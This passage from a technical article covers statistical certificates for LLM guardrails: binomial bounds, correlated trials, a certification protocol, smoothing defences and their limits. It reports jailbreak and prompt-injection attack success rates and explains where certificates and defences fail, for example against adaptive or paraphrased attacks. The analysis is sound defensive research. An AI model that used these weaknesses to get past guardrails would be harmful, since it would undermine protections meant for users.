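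Requiring no bypasses in any of ten types is very strict. A guardrail with a true bypass rate of 0.1% in every type would have only a 0.5% chance of passing ten independent tests of 528 trials each. With about 1,100 trials per type and up to three bypasses allowed in each, it would have about a 77% chance of passing all ten, and the corrected limits would still be below 1%.

The same problem arises when a developer tests many versions of a guardrail and keeps one that passes. If 20 versions each have a true rate of 1%, and each gets its own 299-trial test, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. In the simpler of their two methods, Jawad and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error by the number of candidate prompts. In the other, later candidates depend on earlier test results, so the software restricts what information the search receives from the data used for certification.

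### Why variants of one request are not independent

The binomial formula assumes independent trials. If a guard model misses a request with one spelling mistake, it is more likely to miss the same request with a different mistake. Ten variants of one request therefore provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If there are *m* variants of each request, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same request, then

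effective number of trials = total trials / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

A correlation of 0 means that the outcome for one variant of a request gives no information about the outcome for another, and a correlation of 1 means that the outcomes always match. With 100 requests, ten variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 trials give as much information as 1,000/5.5, or about 182, independent trials. If no variant got through, the upper limit on the bypass rate would be 1.6% based on 182 trials, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 were independent. Testing 100 variants of each request would raise the number of trials to 10,000, but the equivalent number of independent trials only to 198.

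Miller gives a real example with the same structure, from mathematics. The MGSM test contains 250 problems, each translated into several languages, making 2,500 questions in total. When Miller treated the translations of each problem as a group, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. The 2,500 answers therefore carried about as much information as 700 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between answers to versions of the same problem. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

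The loss is greatest when an attacker learns from earlier attempts. In the experiments by Deep and colleagues, each configuration with an output filter went through four campaigns of 5,000 attacks each without a recorded leak. If the 20,000 attacks were independent, the upper limit on the leak rate would be 0.015% per attack. But the attacking model used each round's results to write the next, so the independent trials are the campaigns, not the attacks. Four campaigns without a recorded leak only show that the chance of a leak in a campaign is below 53%.

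Trials can also be related because they use similar attack techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) breaks each jailbreak into its component techniques, ignores the techniques that every jailbreak shares, and measures how much each pair overlaps. It then reduces the effective number of jailbreaks based on this overlap, so that jailbreaks with identical components count as one.

### Repairs for clustered trials

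The simplest fix is to draw many different requests and test each one in a single, randomly chosen variant. The Clopper–Pearson limit then applies directly, with a sample size of 1,000 for 1,000 trials.

If evaluators have only 100 requests, they can count requests instead of variants. A request counts as a bypass if any of its ten variants gets through. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) calls the share of such requests "union coverage". With no bypasses, the upper limit on union coverage is 2.95%. The same limit applies to the average bypass rate over the ten variants, since that average can't exceed union coverage.

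The usual way to keep all the data is the cluster bootstrap. Software draws 100 requests at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and keeps all ten variants of each one it draws. It calculates the bypass rate for this sample, then repeats the process thousands of times. The 95th percentile of these rates is the upper limit. Because each request's variants stay together, the spread of the rates reflects the correlation among those variants.

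However, if the original test had no bypasses, every resample also has none, so the bootstrap gives a limit of zero. The bootstrap is also unreliable with few requests. In simulations with up to 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups consistently gave the stated coverage; the bootstrap and Miller's clustered standard errors did not. The comparison favoured the Bayesian model because the researchers generated the data from that model's assumptions, though they also ran tests with mismatched assumptions for the true rate.

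When bypasses are rare, counting requests is a safer basis for a certificate than the bootstrap. The bootstrap is more useful for estimating a substantial bypass rate from hundreds of requests.

### Which inputs the limit covers

A guard model usually gives identical text the same verdict each time, so running it once on a fixed list of 100 requests gives its exact bypass rate on that list. A confidence interval is only useful for estimating the bypass rate on a larger set of requests that the list represents.

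*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), makes this distinction for language models. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the broader set of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating and what they assume.

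It also recommends mixed models, which can separate differences between questions from inconsistent results on the same question. These models often give narrower intervals but need more assumptions, and a guardrail test with only two or three bypasses provides little data to check those assumptions.

Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from a larger, unseen population. Researchers built most jailbreak collections from whatever attacks they could find or write, not by random sampling. The formula still gives a limit, but it is unclear what population the limit applies to. A developer can solve this by building the population first, for example by listing 20,000 requests and writing software that alters them in ten stated ways, and then drawing the test inputs from it at random. The resulting certificate covers only that population.

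The source can also be as narrow as a single prompt. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply Clopper–Pearson to repeated replies to one prompt. The resulting limit covers the randomness in the model's replies to that prompt and can't be extended to other prompts. It also depends on how the software samples words. In one example, they found no harmful replies at a sampling temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where the model chooses less likely words more often.

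### A protocol in steps

Official guidance covers much of what a certificate needs, although it was written for other tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on choosing, running and reporting benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more detailed advice but explicitly excludes safeguard testing and adversarial probing. This protocol adapts that advice for the bookshop, which wants to certify the guard model that blocks requests for endings.

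1. Fix the system version. The shop records the guard model, its threshold, any software that cleans the input, and all other settings. If the certificate is to cover the assistant's replies too, the record must include the assistant's model, system prompt and sampling settings.

2. Define a trial and a bypass. Here, a trial is one message sent once, and a bypass is a request for an ending that the guard model passes. The definition matters because, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found, changing the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. To certify the guard model against adaptive attackers, the shop would have to count each whole campaign as a trial.

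3. State the input distribution and the perturbation types. The shop lists its source of requests, names ten types of alteration, and keeps the software that produces them. If a type has several variants, it also states how often the software chooses each one.

4. Choose the limit and the sample size beforehand. The shop wants to publish a limit below 1% for each type, with 95% confidence in all ten together. It settles on 1,100 trials per type with at most three bypasses in each, and writes down how it will treat errors and missing results. The Network considers it best practice to document and approve the plan before testing.

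5. Draw the test inputs at random. The shop draws 1,100 different requests that nobody used to train the guard model or set its threshold, and puts each one through all ten types of alteration. The Network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the available items for the final test, but notes that the absolute size of a set matters more than the percentage.

6. Run the trials and judge the outcomes. Each trial starts in a new session, so that an earlier message can't affect a later verdict. *CORE-RL* (2026), a protocol for testing automated controllers, similarly resets its simulator before every trial to keep the outcomes independent. For this guard model, the shop only needs to record each verdict. A test of the assistant's replies would also have to allow for the judge's errors.

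7. Compute a bound for each type. The shop uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit with a permitted error of 0.5%. Three bypasses in 1,100 trials give a limit of just under 1%.

8. Apply the pass rule. If any type has more than three bypasses, the guard model fails. The shop may then improve it and try again, but with fresh requests and a smaller permitted error for each attempt. Ten attempts at the original error level could give a bad guard model up to ten times the intended chance of passing.

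9. State the scope and expiry. The certificate gives the ten limits, the confidence level, the system version, the source of the requests and the number of earlier failed attempts. It expires if the shop changes anything recorded in the first step. Even without such a change, customers may find new ways to ask for endings, so the shop also sets an expiry date. The binomial formula gives no help in choosing that date, which depends on how quickly new kinds of request appear.

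## Published certificates for stated prompt distributions

Researchers have published certificates calculated much like the bookshop's. Some give an upper bound on how often a guardrail fails across many prompts. Others apply to a single prompt and account only for the randomness in the model's replies.

### Choosing a judge prompt that passes

Jawad and colleagues certify system prompts for judges that act as guardrails, using a ceiling on missed attacks. The simpler of their two methods, CPS, has five steps:

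1. Split the labelled examples at random, with 20% for writing prompts, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test.
2. Draw 20 overlapping samples from the first part and run an automatic prompt-writing tool on each, which gives 20 candidate prompts.
3. Try each candidate on the certification attacks and compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit on its miss rate. The total permitted error is 10%, so each candidate gets 0.5%.
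4. Discard every candidate whose limit is above the ceiling.
5. From the rest, pick the one that passes the most harmless certification texts. If none is left, return nothing.

The judge always outputs its most likely answer, so the only randomness is in which texts the sample contains. With at least 90% confidence, the chosen prompt's miss rate on new attacks from the same source is no higher than the ceiling. This guarantee holds even after picking the most useful candidate, because step 3 applies a Bonferroni correction.

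The correction makes the test stricter. Deepset, a public set of direct prompt injections, supplied 149 certification attacks. To pass with a 10% ceiling, a candidate can miss at most five of them (3.4%), while a single candidate chosen in advance could miss nine. BIPIA supplied 903 attacks, so a candidate can miss a larger share of them, about 67 (7.4%).

The second method, CRISP, keeps writing new prompts as results come in. In each round, it rewrites the most useful certified prompt to pass more harmless text and the most promising uncertified prompt to block more attacks. To restrict how much information from the certification attacks reaches the search, the software first computes a limit from the training attacks and rejects the prompt if that limit is too high. Otherwise, it computes a second limit from the certification attacks. If the training limit is higher, the software reports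 to the search only that the check succeeded. If not, it reports a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed budget.

The table shows the results on BIPIA's test split.

| Judge | Ceiling | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: harmless passed | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
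| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | no prompt | no prompt | 1% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | no prompt | no prompt | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its ceiling on the test data, here and on three other datasets. Across BIPIA and Deepset, CPS returned no prompt in four of 12 settings, while CRISP always returned one. Jawad and colleagues also re-split BIPIA 50 times and ran CRISP on each split with ceilings of 20% and 30%. It found a prompt in 99 of the 100 runs, and all 99 prompts stayed within their ceilings, with average miss rates of 9% and 15%. All the splits came from the same pool of attacks, so these runs test the statistics but not how the prompts handle other attacks.

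These ceilings are high for a guardrail, and even the most permissive prompt in the table blocks 11% of harmless documents. The certificate guarantees only that the chosen prompt passes nearly as much harmless text as the best certified candidate, so it does not limit how much harmless text is blocked. With CPS and BIPIA's 897 harmless documents, the guaranteed gap is at most about 12 percentage points, and this guarantee requires another 10% of permitted error.

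Both methods set aside most of the labelled data for certification. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) instead use the same data to fine-tune and certify a guard model. They correct for every version that training could have produced, and the correction is smaller for versions with a shorter compressed description. One very small update to Llama Guard 3 8B takes only 80 bits before compression. On a dataset of about 300,000 examples, such small updates gave 95% limits of 17% to 23% on the share of wrong verdicts, depending on the guard model. A standard fine-tuning method gave a limit of 100%, which is uninformative. These limits count both kinds of error together, so the bypass rate could be higher.

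### When attacks differ from the certification sample

A certified miss rate below 10% is pooled across attacks, so one kind of attack could still get through every time. Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover adaptive attackers and can become invalid if the attacks, the users or the judge model change.

A test of repeated attempts used 30 attacks from BIPIA, with up to 100 altered versions of each, and counted an attack as missed if the judge passed any version. Prompts from two tools that maximise average accuracy reached miss rates of 80%, one within 40 versions and the other within 100. The miss rate for the CRISP prompt with a 10% ceiling never exceeded 7%.

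The 7% is two of 30 attacks, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 22%, so the test does not establish a rate below 10%. With GPT-4o mini, the judge in this test, CRISP's 10% prompt also blocked 42% of harmless documents. The researchers did not apply the same alterations to harmless documents, so the prompt may have resisted the attacks partly by blocking any unusual text. They also prepared the altered versions in advance and used the same ones against every prompt, so no attacker adapted to the judge.

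Studies of related methods show that such guarantees can fail badly on different data. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) set a threshold for when a model should decline to answer, then applied it to other datasets. The error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), the statistical procedure that CPS uses failed in all ten runs at a 20% target when medical questions came in a non-random order. Neither study tested a guardrail, but both procedures assume, as Jawad and colleagues do, that future cases resemble the calibration sample.

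### Writing the distribution as a program

An evaluator can also generate the prompts instead of drawing them from a collection. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this. The bookshop's program could pick a novel at random, pick a way of asking for its ending, and add sentences urging the assistant to comply. Each run produces one prompt, sends it to the model and has the reply judged. Lumos then computes bounds on the probability of the desired behaviour.

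One of their tests measured whether two small open models would reveal private email addresses. The researchers wrote ten requests using public emails from Enron, a former US energy company. For each request, they generated 50 prompts by adding random mixtures of jailbreak instructions. The models had no separate guard model, so this tested their training.

Lumos did not estimate the risk for each prompt by sampling replies. It used a tool that Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) present in *BEAVER*. A model's possible replies form a tree, in which each branch adds one token with a known probability. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply and checks the finished ones. At any point, it can calculate two bounds on the probability of a safe reply:

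lower bound = total probability of the replies found to be safe

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the replies found to be unsafe

The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the replies that BEAVER hasn't yet resolved. For a single prompt, the bounds are certain, given the rule that decides which replies are safe. Lumos averages the bounds over the 50 prompts and widens the resulting interval to allow for the small sample, which gives 95% confidence for each request. The table shows the averages over the ten requests.

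| Model | Probability of a safe reply, with jailbreak text | Probability of a safe reply, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 39% to 90% | 18% to 100% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 52% to 76% | 55% to 76% |

### Why jailbreak text raised a lower bound

Llama's lower bound is 39% with jailbreak text and 18% without it, more likely because the jailbreak text made the replies easier to check than because it made the model safer. A model can word a refusal in so many ways that BEAVER has to leave many of them unresolved. The jailbreak text included an instruction to return only an address, which leaves fewer likely replies. Wadhwa and colleagues note that the search takes more work when replies are longer or more varied.

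The harm from jailbreak text is clearer in the upper bounds on Llama's chance of not leaking. Without jailbreak text, all ten bounds were 100%, so the test did not prove that the model would leak anything. With it, four fell below 100%. The lowest was 56%, which means at least a 44% chance of a leak for that request.

The small sample also limits what the test can prove. Even if BEAVER showed that every reply to all 50 prompts was safe, the allowance for sampling would be 20.87 percentage points, so the lower bound could not exceed 79.13%. Qwen reached that maximum on three requests with jailbreak text and on six without it.

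Chaudhary and colleagues report that Qwen has, on average across ten requests, at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. The chance was at least 79% for three of the requests, but the test established no minimum above zero for the other seven. Qwen's average upper bound was the same with and without jailbreak text, so the 24% figure is not evidence that the jailbreak text had any effect.

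The researchers also sampled one reply per prompt, which gave a 94% to 99% chance of a safe reply for both models. For Qwen, this range doesn't overlap with the 52% to 76% from BEAVER. They attribute this to sampling with each model's default settings, whereas BEAVER considers all possible replies. That explanation seems incomplete, because BEAVER found that for three of the requests, almost all of Qwen's probability was on replies that leak an address. Different sampling settings could hardly make those replies safe. The two tests may also have differed in another way, such as what they counted as a leak.

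### Rare harms from one prompt

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt once in a million tries. A sample of 1,000 replies will contain no harmful ones 99.9% of the time. When it contains none, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the harmful-reply rate is zero, because a model that never gives a harmful reply would produce the same result. An evaluator would need about 690,000 replies for an even chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

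Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful replies instead of waiting for them to turn up. Their method also explores the tree of possible replies:

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt from an unrestricted model. Run them through the model under test and find the average difference in its internal activations.
2. Score each unfinished reply by how far its activations point in the harmful direction and how probable it is.
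3. Extend the reply with the highest score, and check the results.
4. When a reply becomes harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it. The method assumes that a harmful reply stays harmful whatever comes next.

The total probability of the harmful replies found is a lower bound on the probability of harm. If the search finds two separate harmful replies with probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0001, the chance of harm is at least 0.0005, because any other harmful replies can only add to it. The bound still holds if the scoring rule is poor, but it is less useful.

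The researchers limited sampling and guided search to 1,000 generated tokens each, enough for roughly 10 to 100 sampled replies. These results are for a temperature of 1.0, with only the ten most likely next tokens considered at each step.

| Model and subject of the prompt | Sampling, 95% interval | Guided search, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B), explosives | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Phi-4, explosives | 0 to 26.4% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
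| Llama 3.1 (8B), explosives | 0 to 6.4% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), bank robbery | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

In the first three rows, guided search proves that harmful replies are possible even though sampling found none, but it doesn't show how common they are. The first model's true rate could be anywhere from four in ten million to about 5%. In the last row, harmful replies were common enough to appear in the sample, and sampling gave a lower limit millions of times higher than guided search did.

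The bounds are also a poor way to compare models, because they depend on how much the search finds. When the search considered 20 possible next tokens instead of 10, the bound for Llama 3.1 on explosives rose from about 10⁻¹⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. In most of the tests, the researchers counted a reply as harmful if it contained any word on a short list. For one of the bank robbery prompts, the list included "fire" and "tunnel". The method proves that the model can produce those words, which isn't always the same as giving useful help.

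Wadhwa and colleagues object that this method can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Their own version of it, given the same budget per prompt as BEAVER, identified fewer prompts as risky and none as safe. However, BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, and the tests capped replies at 16 or 32 tokens.

Evaluators who want an estimate instead of a guarantee can use importance sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers sampled replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weighted them by how likely the original model was to give them. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

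### Bounds over prompts and bounds over outputs

| Certificate | What is random | What it bounds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jawad and colleagues | Which attacks and harmless texts are in the sample | The judge's miss rate, from above | 90% |
| Chaudhary and colleagues, email test | The jailbreak text added to a request | The average probability of a safe reply, from both sides | 95% for each request |
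| Nazeri and colleagues, guided search | The model's reply to one prompt | The probability of a harmful reply, from below | Certain |

A bound on one prompt covers only that prompt, while a low average over many prompts can hide a few that fail every time.

Wadhwa and colleagues addressed both problems by using the two kinds of bound together. For each task, they combined ordinary requests with adversarial system prompts and drew 300 of the resulting prompts at random. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that the model had more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule being tested. They then applied Clopper–Pearson to the number of risky prompts.

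In the privacy task, at least 42% of the prompts were risky for each of five open models, with 95% confidence. In the toxic language task, at least 83% of the prompts were risky for three of the models, while the proven minimum was 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for a larger Qwen3 model. These are lower limits, so more of the prompts may be risky for the Qwen3 models.

### Who chooses the distribution

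The main objection to all these certificates is that attackers don't draw their prompts from the evaluator's distribution but search for whatever works.

Chaudhary and colleagues reply that with so many possible inputs, some failures are inevitable, so statistical certificates are the strongest guarantee available for real systems. They add that an evaluator can easily edit a Lumos program as attacks change, although this helps only once someone has noticed the new attacks. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish a certified rate for each distribution, which others could recompute using the prompts they expect to receive. According to Lamb and colleagues, the certification sample can include adversarial prompts, but any change to the prompt distribution, the model or its system prompt requires a new certificate. Jawad and colleagues regard a certified prompt as one layer of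 defence among several. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which certifies models using imperfect judges, also warns against relying on statistical certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

The objection is much weaker when a certificate shows that a system fails. An attacker who knows the distribution can draw prompts from it and succeed at the average rate, and one who chooses the best prompts will do at least as well. Unlike proof of a low failure rate, proof of a high one therefore still applies when attackers choose their prompts. The clearest results from Lumos, BEAVER and guided search are proofs of failure, but a developer deciding whether to release a guardrail needs proof of a low failure rate. Only Jawad and colleagues offer this for attacks on a guardrail, and the objection applies most strongly to their guarantee.

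## Certificates that cover every small change to a prompt

Because attackers search for prompts that get through, some researchers try to certify that a guard model gives the same verdict on a particular text and on every text within a stated distance of it. The distance is usually a number of edits, each inserting, deleting or replacing one word or token. An attacker who makes no more edits than the certificate allows can't change the verdict, whichever edits they choose.

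Checking all these texts one at a time is impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about two million ways to replace one word of a 40-word message and about two trillion ways to replace two.

### Randomized smoothing step by step

Randomized smoothing avoids the search by classifying randomly altered copies of the text and taking the majority label. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes an early version for images that removes random pixels. For text, the method can delete random words instead.

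Suppose the bookshop wants to certify its guard model's verdict on a 40-word message asking for an ending. The counts here are invented.

1. Make 1,000 copies of the message, deleting each word with a probability of 80%. About eight words remain in a typical copy.
2. Run the guard model on every copy. It votes to block 960 of them.
3. Take the majority verdict, which is to block.
4. Compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. With 95% confidence, the guard model would block at least 94.8% of copies if the shop could make endlessly many.
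5. Work out how many edits it would take to bring that share down to 50%.

Suppose an attacker replaces one word. The software deletes the new word from 80% of the copies, and those copies could equally have come from the original message, so the attacker can influence only the other 20%. If the attacker replaces *r* words, the software deletes all of them from a fraction 0.8^*r* of the copies, so the attacker can influence at most a fraction 1 − 0.8^*r*.

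| Words replaced | Largest share of votes affected | Lowest possible share of votes to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 74.8% |
| 2 | 36% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 46.0% |

The certificate covers up to two edits. With three, an attacker might change the outcome of the vote, but the calculation doesn't show that such an attack exists. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) prove in *CERT-ED* that the same radius also covers inserted and deleted words. A certificate that covers only replacements no longer applies if an attacker inserts even one word.

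Deleting more words gives a larger radius. If the guard model did equally well with 90% of the words missing, the certificate would cover five edits, but only about four words would remain in each copy. Developers usually train the guard model on texts with missing words to help it classify such copies correctly.

Smoothing can certify a wrong verdict, because it guarantees only that the verdict is stable. If the guard model misclassified an indirect request as harmless and passed 960 of its 1,000 copies, the same calculation would guarantee that it also passed every message within two edits of that request. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the verdict is both correct and guaranteed to hold within a given number of edits.

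### How many edits real certificates cover

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED on news topics, film reviews, spam and two collections of unreliable news. None is a guardrail task, but spam filtering comes close. The median certificate covered two edits for film reviews, six for spam emails averaging 228 words, and eight for one of the unreliable news collections, whose articles averaged 385 words. Smoothing lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points.

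The six edits certified for spam are the most that any classifier could achieve at a 90% deletion rate, because replacing seven words could change more than half the votes, enough to overturn even a unanimous result. To certify more edits, the developer would have to delete more of the text.

Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and remain recognisable, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text. It reports that the median number of texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED results, each additional edit multiplied the number of texts by a million or more, so this gain is probably equivalent to about five more edits.

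### Certificates against added text

A simpler certificate is available if the attacker can only add text to the end of a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a method called erase-and-check, which deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit. A filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

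If the added text is no longer than the limit, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The attack therefore can't raise the bypass rate above the filter's rate on plain requests. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports certified detection rates of 92% and 99% for two filters.

The guarantee takes extra computing time and causes more false alarms. With a limit of 20 tokens, the filter makes 21 checks. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, the system could block up to 21% of them.

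### SmoothLLM and its assumption

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) applied the voting idea to the protected model itself. Their software changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, sends each copy to the model, and follows the majority of the replies. They had found that automatically generated attacks often stop working when a few characters change.

Based on that observation, SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the attack is a suffix that always fails once at least *k* of its characters have changed. Under this assumption, the certificate gives the probability that the majority of copies would defeat the attack. The guarantee doesn't apply to a suffix that sometimes still works after *k* changes. The deletion certificates above don't need this assumption because they hold for any edits up to the limit.

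Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two older open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, using attacks built from 500 harmful prompts. Success declined gradually and did not drop to zero at any fixed number of changes. For searched suffixes against Llama 2, with characters replaced at random, they fitted this curve:

attack success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

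The curve starts at 30.5%, falls to 4.4% after six changes, and levels off at 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least *k* characters of its suffix have changed. If X is the number of changes that land in the suffix, the probability α that one altered copy defeats the attack satisfies

α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ *k*)

With *N* copies, the probability that the vote defeats the attack is

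Σ C(*N*, *t*) × α^*t* × (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

Putting the lower limit for α into this formula gives the new certificate. With ε at zero, it reduces to the original assumption.

In their example, a developer wants to stop at least 95% of such attacks. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the software changes 24 characters at random. With *k* = 6 and ε = 0.05, at least six changes land in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 92.9%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies, for which the formula gives a defence rate above 99.99%. Three copies would be enough to meet the 95% target, with a rate of 98.6%.

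These figures are probably too optimistic, because the fitted curve is an average over many suffixes, while the formula is valid only if ε holds for each one. If every suffix works on 5% of altered copies, a vote among ten copies stops nearly all attacks. But suppose one suffix in 20 works on every copy and the rest never work. The average is still 5%, yet voting stops only 95% of attacks, however many copies there are. Researchers would have to report how often each suffix works to distinguish these cases. The 1.3% floor could mean that a few suffixes still work after almost any change.

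The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. A developer has to refit the curve for each combination of model and attack. Attacks that reword the request still worked after more character changes than attacks that add a suffix found by search.

### The noise-augmented framework

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) return to random removal, without assuming anything about how fragile an attack is. Their software hides a random selection of the user's tokens from the model but always keeps the developer's text, such as the system prompt. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful prompts with tokens missing, which they call noise-augmented alignment tuning.

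The model classifies many such versions. The software then computes a one-sided Clopper–Pearson confidence limit with a permitted error of 0.001. If the limit doesn't show a majority for either verdict, the system abstains, which doesn't count towards certified accuracy.

When the model saw 70% of the user's tokens, the reported success rate of attack suffixes found by search fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Certificates covered an average of 14.6 edits, and certified accuracy was 89.4%. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. Response time rose from 0.85 to 1.95 seconds, which almost certainly excludes the 100,000 samples used for certification. All the certification runs together took about 450 GPU-hours.

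However, the certified radii cannot be right. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a token the attacker changed appears in 70% of the copies. A classifier that fails on every copy containing that token would get 70% of the votes wrong, so no certificate that holds for every classifier can cover even one edit.

The error is in the theorem. Let ρ be the probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens, and let the margin be the difference between the two verdicts' vote shares. According to the theorem, a verdict is safe if the margin exceeds 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives a threshold of 2(1 − ρ). The proof's condition matches the standard one, which *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, ρ is 0.3 for one edit. The proof's condition then requires a margin above 1.4, which is impossible because a margin can't be larger than 1.

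Even the theorem's weaker condition would allow at most seven edits with a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies and a permitted error of 0.001, so it can't explain the reported average of 14.6. The stricter condition in the proof allows at most one edit when the model sees 30% of the tokens and six when it sees 10%. At 10%, the model scored 34.2% on a general-knowledge test, about half its score when it saw most of the text. Having a separate guard model vote on the shortened copies would avoid that loss, because the protected model could read the whole prompt.

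The measured fall in attack success doesn't depend on the theorem, so it may still be real. But it was measured using standard attack methods, so it is test evidence, not a certificate.

### Paraphrases and the limits of counting edits

The main objection to all these methods is that the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning differs. A customer could ask "Who is the murderer?" or "Which character turns out to be guilty in the end?" These requests mean almost the same thing but have hardly a word in common, so a certificate that covers up to two edits to one gives no guarantee for the other.

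A certificate can also force a guard model to block harmless messages. If the model blocks "Tell me the ending" with a certified radius of two, it must also block "Please don't tell me the ending", which is only two insertions away. A larger radius would cause more such mistakes.

Random changes are less effective against reworded attacks in practice too. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on Vicuna in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. The table shows attack success rates for searched suffixes and for two methods that write fluent prompts, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo. The last column shows how often the model followed harmless instructions correctly.

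| Defence | Searched suffix | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

SmoothLLM stopped most of the suffixes, but both kinds of fluent prompt still worked about half the time. It also nearly halved the rate at which the model followed harmless instructions.

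Pratap and colleagues tested six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, some from public sources and some they wrote themselves. The average attack success rate was 13.3% with no defence, 13.2% with erase-and-check, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts even without a defence, so the averages depend mostly on the other two.

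Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences sometimes make models less safe, citing Microsoft's Phi-4, whose bypass rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. But this 14-point rise may not be a real effect. Phi-4's rate was 13 points lower, at 11%, with a filter that blocks improbable-looking text, even though the filter flagged none of the prompts and so couldn't have protected the model. The test does show that none of these defences gave consistent protection against fluent prompts.

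### Replies to the paraphrase objection

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random character noise with paraphrases meant to preserve meaning, such as summaries and translations. Lin and colleagues first damage each copy at random, then have it rewritten into normal text. As the table shows, both methods helped against fluent attacks and preserved most of the model's usefulness. With ten copies, the two-stage method took 7.7 seconds per prompt instead of 0.7, while two copies took 1.6 seconds.

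Lin and colleagues also give a guarantee for any voting defence. The vote defeats an attack with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses each altered copy with probability

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2*N*))

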